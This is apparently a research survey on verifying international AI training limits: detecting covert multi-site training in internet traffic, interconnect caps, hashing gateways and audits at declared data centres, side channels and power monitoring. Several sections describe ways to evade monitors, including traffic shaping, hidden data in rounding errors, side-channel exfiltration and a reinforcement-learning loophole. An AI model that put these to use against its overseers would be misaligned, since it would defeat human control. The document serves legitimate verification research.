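There is good evidence that the largest runs need several sites and that these sites have to exchange data. The rest of the argument depends on who controls the networks and on measurements that nobody seems to have made.

### How much fits on one site

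An older worry about AI agreements was that dangerous AI might eventually need only a few programmers in a few rooms. Such a project would have no traffic between sites, so network monitoring could not find it. Instead, AI projects have mostly come to use more computation, and the largest runs of late 2026 probably use several times 10^27 FLOP.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that a single site would need about 20,000 H100s to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. The chips would draw as much electricity as 26,000 American homes. Parshall assumes that a hidden site would look suspicious if it used more than a fifth of its host's electricity. Under this assumption, only about fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough to hide 20,000 chips.

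A patient operator doesn't need a second site for smaller runs. By the same calculation, 2,048 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about two years. They would draw 3.3 megawatts, well below the roughly 10 megawatts at which Parshall considers a facility easy to find by satellite. Reaching the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take only about 20 H100s.

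Better algorithms will make this easier. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. The old worry would then be realistic for models with today's abilities. But better algorithms would not help a secret project keep up with open competitors, because they would have the same algorithms and far more chips. The assumption that a secret project needs many sites is therefore safe only if the danger comes from matching the frontier rather than from reaching a fixed level of ability.

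### The price of a slow connection

Low-communication training greatly reduces the traffic between sites but doesn't eliminate it. Rahman estimated how much it would cost to train with less traffic. The table gives the cheapest hardware for a 10^25 FLOP training run when no site has more than 16 H100-equivalents.

| Connection speed per site | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Mbps | 16 | $13 million |
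| 300 Mbps | 23 | $19 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

Cutting the bandwidth from 100 Mbps to 10 Mbps makes the hardware about 90 times as expensive. The last row is the least reliable, because it assumes more than 1,500 copies of the model, while the experiments behind the estimates used at most 16. Still, the table supports the premise that the sites have to exchange data at tens of megabits per second.

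The steep rise in cost is a reason to cap internet speeds, and Rahman thinks a cap would be highly effective against private groups, though not against states, if a government could impose one. He advises against it because a fast connection costs very little compared with the chips at each site, and there are too many broadband customers to audit. A cap of 10 Mbps would also leave everyone with about a thirtieth of the average American download speed, and Rahman rates the burden on society as "extreme". The draft treaty has a much looser rule, which counts chips as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, 250 times the speed Rahman assumes in most of his estimates.

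### Who can see the links

Large sites can use private fibre, as in Epoch AI's hypothetical network of 23 sites, so that no internet provider carries the gradients. Smaller sites would probably use ordinary connections, which their providers can observe. But each provider sees only its own customers, so if a project spread 34 sites across ten providers, each provider might see only three or four busy lines.

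Cloud companies have a similar problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews work in which classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy inside cooperating clouds. The classifiers did worse when the training was spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to hide it. They also used measurements of power use and chip activity, which an internet provider doesn't have.

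A government could try to combine the records of many providers, but researchers looking for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under remote control, found this difficult. Bilge, Balzarotti and colleagues (2012) wrote in *DISCLOSURE* that one of the main obstacles to wide-area detection is that raw network data is generally unavailable because of technical and administrative restrictions. They designed their system to use flow records instead.

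When a state runs the project, its domestic providers will not report it. If every site is in the same country, foreign observers may see nothing unless they have secretly tapped a cable there. Baker and colleagues don't include internet-wide monitoring among their six layers of verification, but their layer on national intelligence mentions signals intelligence, the interception of communications by intelligence agencies. A country may be able to use it without anyone's consent, but they call its effectiveness unclear and note that third parties would find the results hard to verify. A government could therefore be unable to prove to others that a rival was cheating, even if the intercepts had convinced it.

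A government has the best visibility when it is looking for a private project on its own territory, because it can order domestic providers to hand over records.

### Telling training from ordinary traffic

Rahman doubts that a monitor could recognise a project even if it could see the links between its sites. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so the monitor would have to rely on its volume and routing. The modelled runs exceed 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 Mbps of traffic per site, which is below the capacity of the average American household connection (310 Mbps for downloads and 57 Mbps for uploads). An operator with spare capacity could use traffic shaping to disguise the exchanges without slowing the chips, and relays would make it harder to connect the sites to each other.

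Of the six countermeasures Rahman rates, monitoring by internet providers is the only one he rates "very low" in effectiveness against both states and private groups. He does not recommend it, and says more research is needed to find out whether any method of detection is feasible, although evaders appear to have the advantage.

The comparison with household connections is weaker than it looks, because average speeds measure what a line can carry, not how much people use it. A line that carried 40 Mbps day and night would move 13 TB a month, about as much as two or three nonstop ultra-high-definition video streams. Households mostly download, whereas a training site also uploads a lot.

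But a site with 16 H100s is unlikely to be in a house. Parshall estimates that it would use as much electricity as 20 households, and would probably need extra air conditioning all year round. Its traffic is better compared with that of business premises, where backups, security cameras and servers can produce steady uploads. Upload volume alone would not reveal a site there, so Rahman's conclusion still holds, though for a different reason.

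*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI, goes further and describes each site's computing and bandwidth use in such a run as indistinguishable from that of non-AI work, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The closest experiments involve federated learning on small devices. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that different types of model produce distinguishable traffic. Shuvo and colleagues reached a similar result over Wi-Fi, but acknowledge that their system works only in a closed world and can't reliably separate federated learning from unrelated traffic. A search of the internet would consist almost entirely of making that separation.

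No one seems to have published an experiment on detecting low-communication training of a language model in real internet traffic, so Rahman's "very low" is a judgement based on the volumes involved rather than a measured failure rate. A first test wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could record the connections of willing participants in a public run like Covenant-72B, mix the recordings with ordinary business traffic, and measure how often a classifier correctly identifies the training connections.

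### What the search for hidden mining shows

Detecting cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent with real results. Miners use computers to search for numbers that earn them new coins, and most join a pool, whose server hands out work and divides the rewards. Criminals mine on hijacked machines, and employees sometimes mine at their employer's expense. As in a scattered training run, many machines compute heavily and keep contacting a common server, often over encrypted connections.

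Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MineHunter*, monitored traffic at the network entrance of a large campus office building for a month. They compared the timing of each connection with when the cryptocurrency's network created new blocks, the batches of transactions that miners compete to complete. Their system caught 99.7% of the mining, and 97% of its flags were correct. A covert training run has no public timetable that would allow the same comparison.

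Xi, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *MineShark*, tested the same method on different recordings. It caught only 76.5% of the mining and wrongly flagged 9.2% of the ordinary traffic. They then ran their own system, which looks for repeating sequences of packet sizes and times, for ten months on the connection between a campus and the internet. It found 105 mining pools before the commercial security systems on the same network did, by an average of five days for unencrypted mining and nineteen for encrypted mining. When the researchers disguised the mining traffic in simple ways, by adding dummy packets, padding the real ones and splitting some of them up, the system still caught 90.5% of it.

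These results are encouraging for traffic analysis, but false-alarm rates were much higher on live traffic than in the laboratory. Two older classifiers wrongly flagged 2.5% and 6.8% of ordinary traffic in the laboratory, but both flagged more than 30% of what they examined once Xi and colleagues added traffic from the campus connection. One version of their own model had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in the laboratory but flagged 2.2% of live traffic. Real mining was much too rare to explain the difference.

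The system was usable only because it checked its alarms. It looked at everyone who contacted a suspicious address and discarded the address if nearly all the visits seemed harmless. It then watched the remaining addresses and contacted some of them, posing as a miner. These checks removed more than 99.3% of the false alarms and left about 100 suspicious addresses a day.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoCatch*, show that contacting suspected pools works well because most pools use a standard protocol, Stratum, and a pool that wants customers answers anyone who sends the right greeting. The researchers contacted 149 known pool addresses and received a recognisable answer from 147. They report that this check brings the false-alarm rate below 5%, compared with about 30% for typical systems.

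A covert project has no customers, and its operator controls the software at both ends, so its servers don't have to respond to strangers. A verifier therefore couldn't identify them by contacting them, which is the check that made the search for miners practical. Mining messages are also unusually easy to recognise. In Shi and colleagues' data, more than half of mining packets were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with fewer than 10% of packets in ordinary traffic. A 2 GB training update would probably look more like an ordinary large file transfer.

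### Six hundred sites among a hundred million lines

Botnet detectors can work well using traffic patterns alone. Yen and Reiter (2010), in *Telling P2P file-sharing and bots apart*, used flow records from the edge of a university network to detect 87.5% of the machines in the Storm botnet, with a false-alarm rate of 0.47%. *CoCoSpot* (2019) reports recognising more than 88% of the control traffic of over 20 botnets, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

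Suppose that a detector for covert training did about as well, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It monitors a country with 100 million internet lines, of which 600 serve hidden sites. That is close to the 625 sites, with $441 million worth of hardware, that Rahman estimates would be needed to match the training of Llama 3.1-405B, a large Meta model from 2024. The detector would flag

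600 × 0.9 = 540 real sites

99,999,400 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 innocent lines

Only one flag in about 186 would be right. The table shows the effect of other false-alarm rates, with the hit rate held at 90%.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent lines flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 35% |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 84% |

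For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.00054%, or one in 185,000 innocent lines. That is about 185 times lower than the example detector's rate.

Published false-alarm rates also make the problem look easier than it is, because many apply to a single connection or a short period rather than a whole line. If a line makes 1,000 connections a day and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, the line has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day.

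However, a verifier may not need most flags to be right. If finding one site is enough to expose the project, inspectors could visit flagged lines at random, and about 560 visits would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 540 real sites. A government could carry out that many visits in its own country. Parshall points out that OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

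Carrying out 560 inspections would be impractical between rival states. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year under their arms-control agreements between 2011 and 2022. At that pace, 560 inspections would take 31 years. Small projects are much harder to find, even within a state's own borders. If the project had only two sites and the detector flagged both, inspectors would have to visit more than three quarters of the 100,000 flagged lines for the same 95% chance.

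Searching fewer lines helps more than any plausible improvement in the classifier. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States use enough electricity to hide 16 H100s. If these included all 600 hidden sites, and the verifier ran the same detector only on the 235,000, it would flag about 235 innocent sites and 540 hidden ones, so 70% of the flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher than before, since large users of electricity often have busy networks. But even at a rate of 1%, nearly one flag in five would be correct.

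### Looking more than once

Testing lines repeatedly looks like an easy way to reduce false alarms. If the detector tested every line on three separate days and reported only those it flagged every time, an innocent line would have one chance in a billion of being reported. The detector would still report about 437 of the 600 real sites, and probably no innocent ones.

This works only if the errors on different days are independent, and they usually aren't. An office that sends large encrypted backups to another branch will produce much the same traffic on Tuesday as on Monday. If a tenth of the 100,000 false alarms come from lines whose normal traffic always resembles training, about 10,000 innocent lines will stay on the list however long the verifier watches.

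Xi and colleagues encountered this in their search for miners, where a limited number of popular services repeatedly set off the detector. Because the same services kept recurring, the system could recognise and ignore most of them within about five days. A verifier could similarly remove a line from the list after checking it once, if it had a way to check.

Watching for longer also helps against an operator who is hidden most of the time. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter at a monitored data centre. The most effective hiding method concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

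That detector detects the rhythm of conventional training, which may repeat dozens of times in five minutes. Sites that exchange updates every 20 minutes do so only 72 times a day, so a traffic monitor would need a much longer record to find a rhythm. Long records have helped to find miners, as in *Enhancing DeCrypto* by Koumar, Plný and Čejka, which bases its detector on the long-term periodic behaviour of mining traffic.

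### Shared contacts

The pattern of who communicates with whom is probably more useful than the traffic on any single connection, because a hijacked computer's contact with the server that controls it may look ordinary. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) therefore describes a search that starts from the outside server. The search combines the traffic of all the devices that contact one server and checks whether the group as a whole looks like a botnet.

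The same approach could turn weak evidence about individual lines into strong evidence about a group. Suppose 600 lines all contact one server. A detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% should flag about 540 of them if they belong to a covert project, but only about one if they are innocent and the detector's errors are independent. Even a poor detector, with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, would flag about 300 lines in a covert project and only about 60 in an innocent group.

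But innocent groups can look suspicious too. The customers of a backup company all use the same software and contact the same servers, so a detector that mistakes one of them for a training site may mistake hundreds. A project can also share its server with other people, as the Covenant-72B run did by using Cloudflare's storage. If a million innocent lines used the same storage service, the 0.1% detector would flag about 1,000 of them along with the 540 real sites. The verifier would have to work out whether the extra flags came from a covert project or from an unusual group of customers.

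Some botnets have no central server, and their machines pass commands directly to one another. *BotGrep* (Nagaraja, Mittal and colleagues, 2010) looked for the distinctive web of connections this creates. The researchers inserted artificial botnets into traffic records from an internet provider's long-distance network, and their method found most of the bots with few false alarms. Since the botnets were artificial, the test shows little about how well the method would detect an operator who designs the connections to avoid attention. A project with 34 sites would also create a much smaller web than a botnet with thousands of machines.

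Yen and Reiter's method for separating bots from people who share files may be easier to adapt to this search. It uses the volume of traffic, how often a machine's contacts change, and whether the timing suggests a person or a program. A training site would probably have the same few contacts for months, and the timing of its traffic would probably suggest a program. Many business servers have the same pattern, so these features would narrow the search but not be enough to identify a training site.

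All of these methods need records from many lines, usually from many providers. They could help a government search its own country, but not a foreign one that withholds its records.

### From an address to a machine

A flag is only a probability attached to an internet address. *Detecting Shadow AI*, which covers how companies can find unauthorised AI agents on their networks, points out that traffic analysis can't identify the program or user responsible. Hundreds of devices may share one address. Xi and colleagues needed the campus's own records of which device was using the shared address to trace a miner to a specific machine. If the traffic goes through a commercial relay, the address may lead only to the relay company.

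Even a correct address may lead to a site that looks lawful. Under the draft treaty, a site with 16 H100s doesn't have to register, so inspectors who found one would still have to show that it belonged to a larger run. Rahman warns that a regulator might not be able to prove this.

But he expects that physically inspecting even one site could provide evidence that exposes the whole operation. Newer training methods can continue after losing some of their sites, so he recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits to all the suspected sites. They would need a list of the other sites before the first inspection, and an operator who learns of a raid will have time to empty any site missing from that list.

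## Monitoring traffic at declared data centres

The verifier already knows where a declared data centre is, and finding the site is the hardest part of searching the internet. The owner has agreed to monitoring, so the verifier can put equipment on every cable and ask what each group of chips is for. The permitted traffic may also be small and predictable. If the owner is allowed to use the chips only to serve customers, little more than text should pass between copies of a model. The verifier then only has to notice a large exchange and doesn't have to tell it apart from backups and video streams.

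An owner who accepts monitoring may still cheat. Researchers usually assume a "covert adversary", who exploits any gap in the monitoring as long as the risk of detection is low. This assumption favours the verifier, who needs to catch such an owner only once, whereas in ordinary computer security a defender who fails once may lose the secret.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that verifying rules on AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years, if governments make a serious effort. They would have to install new monitoring hardware and build a facility, checked by both sides, for confidential computations. The monitoring could cap how much data the chips exchange, or record that data for later checking.

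### Interconnect limits

An interconnect limit caps how much data groups of AI chips may exchange with one another. Each group is large enough to hold a complete copy of a model, and chips within a group communicate at full speed. Only training requires the copies to share gradients, so a tight enough cap should stop conventional training and barely affect inference.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed exceeding an agreed networking limit as a possible treaty violation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the mechanism to Kulp and colleagues, who proposed a "Fixed Set" the same year, meaning a few closely connected chips that are hard to network with others. Scher and Thiergart, also in 2024, worked out the theory and calculated tentative limits.

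In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a test on real chips, supervised by Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their procedure, the verifier proposes a limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second, and the owner can negotiate a higher one by showing that its services need it. The owner then installs the verifier's monitoring software, which counts bytes and packets passing between machines. The owner vouches that the software covers every link and that nobody has altered the figures. The verifier then compares the records with the limit.

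The test cluster had two machines, each with two A100 chips, the generation before the H100. The table shows the traffic between the machines.

| Work | Traffic per second |
|---|---|
| Conventional training, two language models | 2–3 GB |
| Low-communication training | Usually none, with spikes of 150–200 MB |
| Proposed limit | 1 MB |
| Generating an image every two seconds | Peaks near 700 kB |
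| Answering in text | About 10 kB |

Generating video needed less communication than generating images because the chips computed for longer between outputs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe image traffic as roughly a tenth of training traffic, but by their own figures training traffic was nearly 3,000 times greater. Loading a model before inference was the only permitted activity that exceeded the limit, so they suggest allowing rare bursts or loading models from a server where the verifier has checked them.

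The low-communication run used DiLoCo to train an 8-billion-parameter model, with the machines exchanging updates only every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still flagged the run, because each exchange produced a spike more than a hundred times the limit. A second rule would flag any hour in which more than 2 GB passed between the machines.

The limit could also work as a physical cap rather than an alarm. At 1 MB per second, the 100 GB would have taken at least 28 hours to send, while the conventional run sent its 10 TB in less than an hour and a half. Newer methods compress their updates much more, but the cap would slow them too. A participant in the Covenant-72B run downloaded up to 38 GB after every 20 minutes of computing. At 1 MB per second, that download would take more than ten hours, making the run about 30 times slower, though better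 compression would reduce the slowdown.

### What a limit can and can't stop

These results come from four chips and small models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their limit largely by looking at graphs of the runs they then classified, so the test doesn't give a false-alarm rate for new cases. They also didn't test experiments, which take up a significant part of AI companies' computing, or other uses of AI chips such as weather simulation.

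The 1 MB limit also wouldn't suit every site. By its proposers' own estimate, a group of 72 chips serving text at full speed needs 1.4 MB per second. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer suggests a much lower limit of 100 kB per second for a rack equivalent to about 100 H100s. This is based on Google, which had about 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month, or about 6,000 tokens (roughly 20 kB) per second for each rack. The estimates differ because the first assumes that every chip is answering customers at full speed, while the second averages real demand over all of Google's chips. A verifier would probably have to set a separate limit for each kind of service.

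A more serious weakness is that the monitoring software ran on the owner's machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" because the owner controls both the measurements and the reports. The software also recorded traffic only every 15 seconds, too infrequently to show short bursts. A separate device that enforces the limit would avoid the sampling problem, and would be harder to spoof if the verifier could inspect it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering company Amodo has built a prototype limiter from programmable network processors.

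Limiting traffic between groups of chips cannot stop training inside one group, and groups are becoming more powerful. A group of 72 Nvidia B200s is equivalent to about 160 H100s. At half its peak speed, it could reach the draft treaty's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in less than five months without sending any gradients to other groups. Reaching the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53 would take the same group about 40 years. Interconnect limits are therefore much better suited to preventing frontier training runs than to enforcing the strictest proposed treaty.

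Traffic monitoring is cheap and simple. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install basic software monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks. The equipment only counts bytes, so the owner can keep all the traffic encrypted. But byte counts can't show which model the chips are running or for what purpose.

### Fingerprinting everything that leaves

Network taps can help answer those questions without showing the traffic to the verifier. They rely on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, even a tiny change gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. An owner who has handed over the hash of a message can't later substitute another without the verifier noticing.

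Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a "Secure Gateway Device" for the links between a data centre and the outside world. It would handle an answer to a customer as follows:

1. The answer reaches the gateway as a series of packets.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender can choose freely, because the owner could hide a message there. It also sends the packets out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
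3. The gateway calculates a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. The owner stores the contents, and both sides record when each hash arrived.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a closed auditing facility.
6. Computers there check that the data gives the same hash. They then run the declared model on the same input to see whether it produces the same output.

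Some of the overwritten header fields have to be random, or outsiders could hijack connections. If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could use them to send hidden messages. So each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway then combines the two.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The owner can check that the verifier receives only the expected hashes by using an optical splitter, a simple glass component that sends a copy of the light in one fibre down a second fibre.

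Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model gives one answer of 120 tokens followed by another of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the owner has to supply both prompts, and the facility has to reproduce those 150 packets exactly, because changing even one token would give a different hash.

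A gateway at the edge of the site is designed to stop the results of secret work from leaving, since the owner can't explain a packet containing part of an undeclared model as the answer to a customer's question. It can't detect gradients passing between the chips inside, but the audits can limit how much secret work those chips do. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the site's computing capacity, little is left for secret work.

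### Why a small sample is enough

The chance of catching at least one false record depends on the share of records that are false, p, and the number checked at random, n:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of records, which helps because a site with 100,000 chips could generate more than a million hashes a second under the example's assumptions. But if only one record in a million is false, the verifier needs about 3 million checks for the same chance.

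The owner has to store everything in case of a challenge. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and assume that it sends each token in a separate 200-byte message. A year's output would fill 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Sending several tokens per message would greatly reduce the amount of data.

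A hash doesn't keep a very short message secret, because the verifier could hash every likely message and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could discover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing at least ten tokens together would prevent this, and a group of 150 packets contains well over ten.

### Recomputing the work

Auditing requires powerful computers that can read the owner's data without leaking it. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes three small clusters inside the owner's data centre. The owner trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three check the same sample, and a result leaves the facility only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the verifier learns little more than that the challenged hashes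 passed.

Rerunning a large model takes fast commercial chips, which neither side can fully trust. In Cankaya's overview, a simple trusted computer gives these chips the declared inputs but withholds the output the owner claims, so a compromised chip can't return the claimed output without running the model.

Cankaya's overview distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the owner has failed the challenge. If the data matches but the model gives a different output, either the owner's declaration was false or there was a technical fault. If the clusters disagree, no result is released and an investigation begins. Innocent faults will happen, and a verifier who treats them all as cheating will soon wreck the agreement. But if the owner can blame every mismatch on a fault, the audits won't deter anyone. The overview leaves the procedure for investigating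 mismatches to future work.

Rounding errors make even honest work hard to reproduce. AI chips round the results of their arithmetic, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Audits that tolerate such differences leave room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues put the room at about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

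200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to move a 1 TB model out of the data centre in less than three days. The figure assumes that every chip is busy and that the owner controls every output, so it is a worst case. Even so, it is more than three times the average upload rate of a Covenant-72B participant. By comparison, an owner who hid messages in faked hardware failures could send only about a thousand bits a day.

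Exact recomputation would close most of this gap. The owner would have to record details such as the software version, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek that suggests large models can run reproducibly with little loss of speed. Cankaya has also reproduced the arithmetic of a 4-billion-parameter model exactly in software, though the program was slow.

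A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it, could eventually replace the auditing facility. Cankaya's overview cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The same chip would need about a third of a second to process them normally. Proving everything would therefore be far too slow, but proving a small random sample might be practical.

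### Prototypes

Parts of these systems exist. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean and Amodo built prototypes with physical taps, in 2025 and 2026 respectively. According to Cankaya's overview, Amodo is also studying whether optical splitters work reliably on the fastest data-centre links, which will help determine whether taps can monitor the traffic between chips.

The complete gateway was only a design in April 2026. A simulation of its packet-cleaning software handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have cleaned packets at that speed with a reprogrammable network switch, but such a switch might not be secure enough for a treaty. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They also call for specialists in computer and physical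 security to attack the design.

### Other ways out of the building

Tapping every network cable is of little use if the owner can send data out another way. Computer memory gives off radio waves, power cables can carry signals, and sound travels through metal and cooling water. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second through a 15 cm concrete wall.

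MIRI argues that the verifier doesn't need to block such side channels completely. If no more than 5,000 bits per second can escape, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, even at one byte per parameter. Training across the boundary would also be impractical, since sending a single 2 GB update like those used for Covenant-72B would take 37 days.

A standard formula gives the most data that a channel can carry:

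C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the frequency range in hertz, S is the signal strength and N is the noise strength. The verifier can reduce C by weakening the signal or adding noise. To limit a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the verifier has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some enclosures built to a US government standard weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but a computer rack needs openings for air, power and cables, which make this harder to achieve.

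MIRI therefore combines cheaper metal enclosures with radio jammers, filters on power cables, sensors and surprise inspections. The sensors scan for signals that shouldn't be there, so an owner who transmits more strongly to overcome the jamming is more likely to be caught. The parts for eight racks worth $32 million would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' value.

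That estimate excludes guards and inspections, which may cost more than the equipment. Each inspection that takes ten racks apart to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The proposal came out of three weeks of research. MIRI expects governments to want a prototype built and tested against attempts to defeat it before they rely on the proposal.

### The problem of reinforcement learning

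Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction that much of this monitoring relies on, between training and inference. Most of its computation goes into generating attempts at tasks, which is inference and does not require exchanging gradients.

Clymer argues that an owner with some undeclared chips could exploit this by generating the attempts at the declared data centres and doing the training on the undeclared chips. If the undeclared chips made up about 5% of the total, training might continue almost as efficiently as before. Some attempts would have to leave the declared sites without the verifier noticing, and new versions of the model would have to get in. Clymer thought the monitoring prototypes of the time left enough slack for both.

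The 5% figure is a large assumption. For a country with a fifth of the world's AI chips, 5% would be about 150,000 H100-equivalents, twice as many as in Rahman's largest hidden project. It is also unclear whether 5% of the chips could keep up with the rest. In the INTELLECT-2 run, the machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the weights. At that ratio, the undeclared 5% of chips could use the output of only another 20%. Clymer replies that most attempts teach a model little, so the owner could train on a small, well-chosen selection.

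Clymer then estimates how strict monitoring would have to be to defeat the scheme. Any one of the measures below would probably be enough against current training methods.

| Measure | Strictness needed | Why it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Account for the site's computing or memory | More than 95% | Too little capacity remains to generate undeclared attempts |
| Wipe the chips' memory | Every few minutes | New versions of the model disappear before they finish loading |
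| Recompute a sample of the output | Hidden data below 0.01% of traffic | Too few attempts can leave |

Such frequent memory wipes look difficult. Cankaya's overview estimates that a verifiable wipe would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of racks and hours for their built-in disks. Recomputation also needs much improvement. Clymer estimates that the hidden share is about 1% for current prototypes. Cankaya and colleagues give a similar estimate of 0.1 bits per token, which is about 0.6% of the 17 bits a token can carry. Exact recomputation could bring the share much closer to zero.

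Clymer first called it an open question whether governments could introduce such measures quickly. According to a later note at the top of the article, developing them at short notice is feasible, some will probably reach the prototype stage within months, and recomputation and memory accounting are the most promising. But Clymer expects developers who look for new training methods to get around the measures in perhaps a year, and possibly sooner if AI systems do the searching.

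The loophole is mainly useful for improving an existing model, because conventional pretraining of a new one requires heavy communication. An agreement meant to freeze the abilities of current models would have to close the loophole, while one that banned only very large pretraining runs could leave it open for longer.

### Should verifiers check only inference?

In late 2026, researchers disagreed about how much effort to put into verifying inference rather than training. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines inference-only verification as establishing that monitored chips do nothing but run permitted models. Training verification means checking that a training run follows agreed rules, such as a FLOP limit. Inference-only verification could support a complete pause in training, while training verification is arguably harder technically but would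 let some training continue.

*Plan A*, a proposal by AI Futures Project, calls for building the capacity to convert existing data centres to verified inference. Lui notes that the project recommends starting with verified inference and moving on to verified training later, and that interest in this order is growing. She warns against committing most of the technical and political effort to inference-only verification, though she doesn't call it useless or want everyone to switch to training.

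Starting with inference makes good engineering sense. A group of racks that only serves customers may need just a few fast links to the outside. MIRI estimates that securing the same racks for pretraining would take hundreds of high-performance optical transceivers, costing several percent of the servers' price. Taps would also have to handle the gradient exchanges, probably by recording random samples of them.

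However, inference-only verification doesn't fit most existing and proposed rules. The EU AI Act and SB 53 don't ban training, and even the draft treaty permits some monitored runs. Where training is legal, detecting it doesn't show that a rule has been broken. The verifier also has to know how large the run is, and perhaps what the model is learning.

Cankaya's overview argues that total FLOP and the split between training and inference are not enough to show whether an owner is following the rules. It calls for evidence that identifies every run of a model, so that auditors can also look for banned uses of a permitted model. However, *Beyond Training* reviews twenty methods for overseeing models in use and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, although fifteen have commercial technology behind them.

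*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that, as a first step, companies regularly report how much computing they devote to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland considers these audited reports necessary for almost any plan to slow AI development short of switching the chips off.

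David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. Whether data centres are shut down or monitored, a company could still do the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors effectively, a weakness Lifland sees in almost any such restriction.

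## Signals that remain when the traffic is hidden

An operator who hides the network traffic still has to buy, house, power and cool the chips, and pay people to look after them. A single large site may send nothing suspicious over the internet, but it uses as much electricity as a city and turns nearly all of it into heat. If the operator divides the same chips among hundreds of small sites, each site looks ordinary from outside, but the project needs more hardware and premises, and more people know about it.

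### The rhythm of training in a power meter

During conventional training, a data centre's power use rises and falls because the chips draw about 30% less power while they exchange gradients than while they compute. Kimpson and colleagues investigated whether a meter on the power cable into a data centre could detect this cycle, which they assume repeats about once a second. The verifier would own the meter, so it would not have to trust the operator's chips or software.

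The cycle varies in length, because an overheating chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency loses the signal when this happens. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency drifts:

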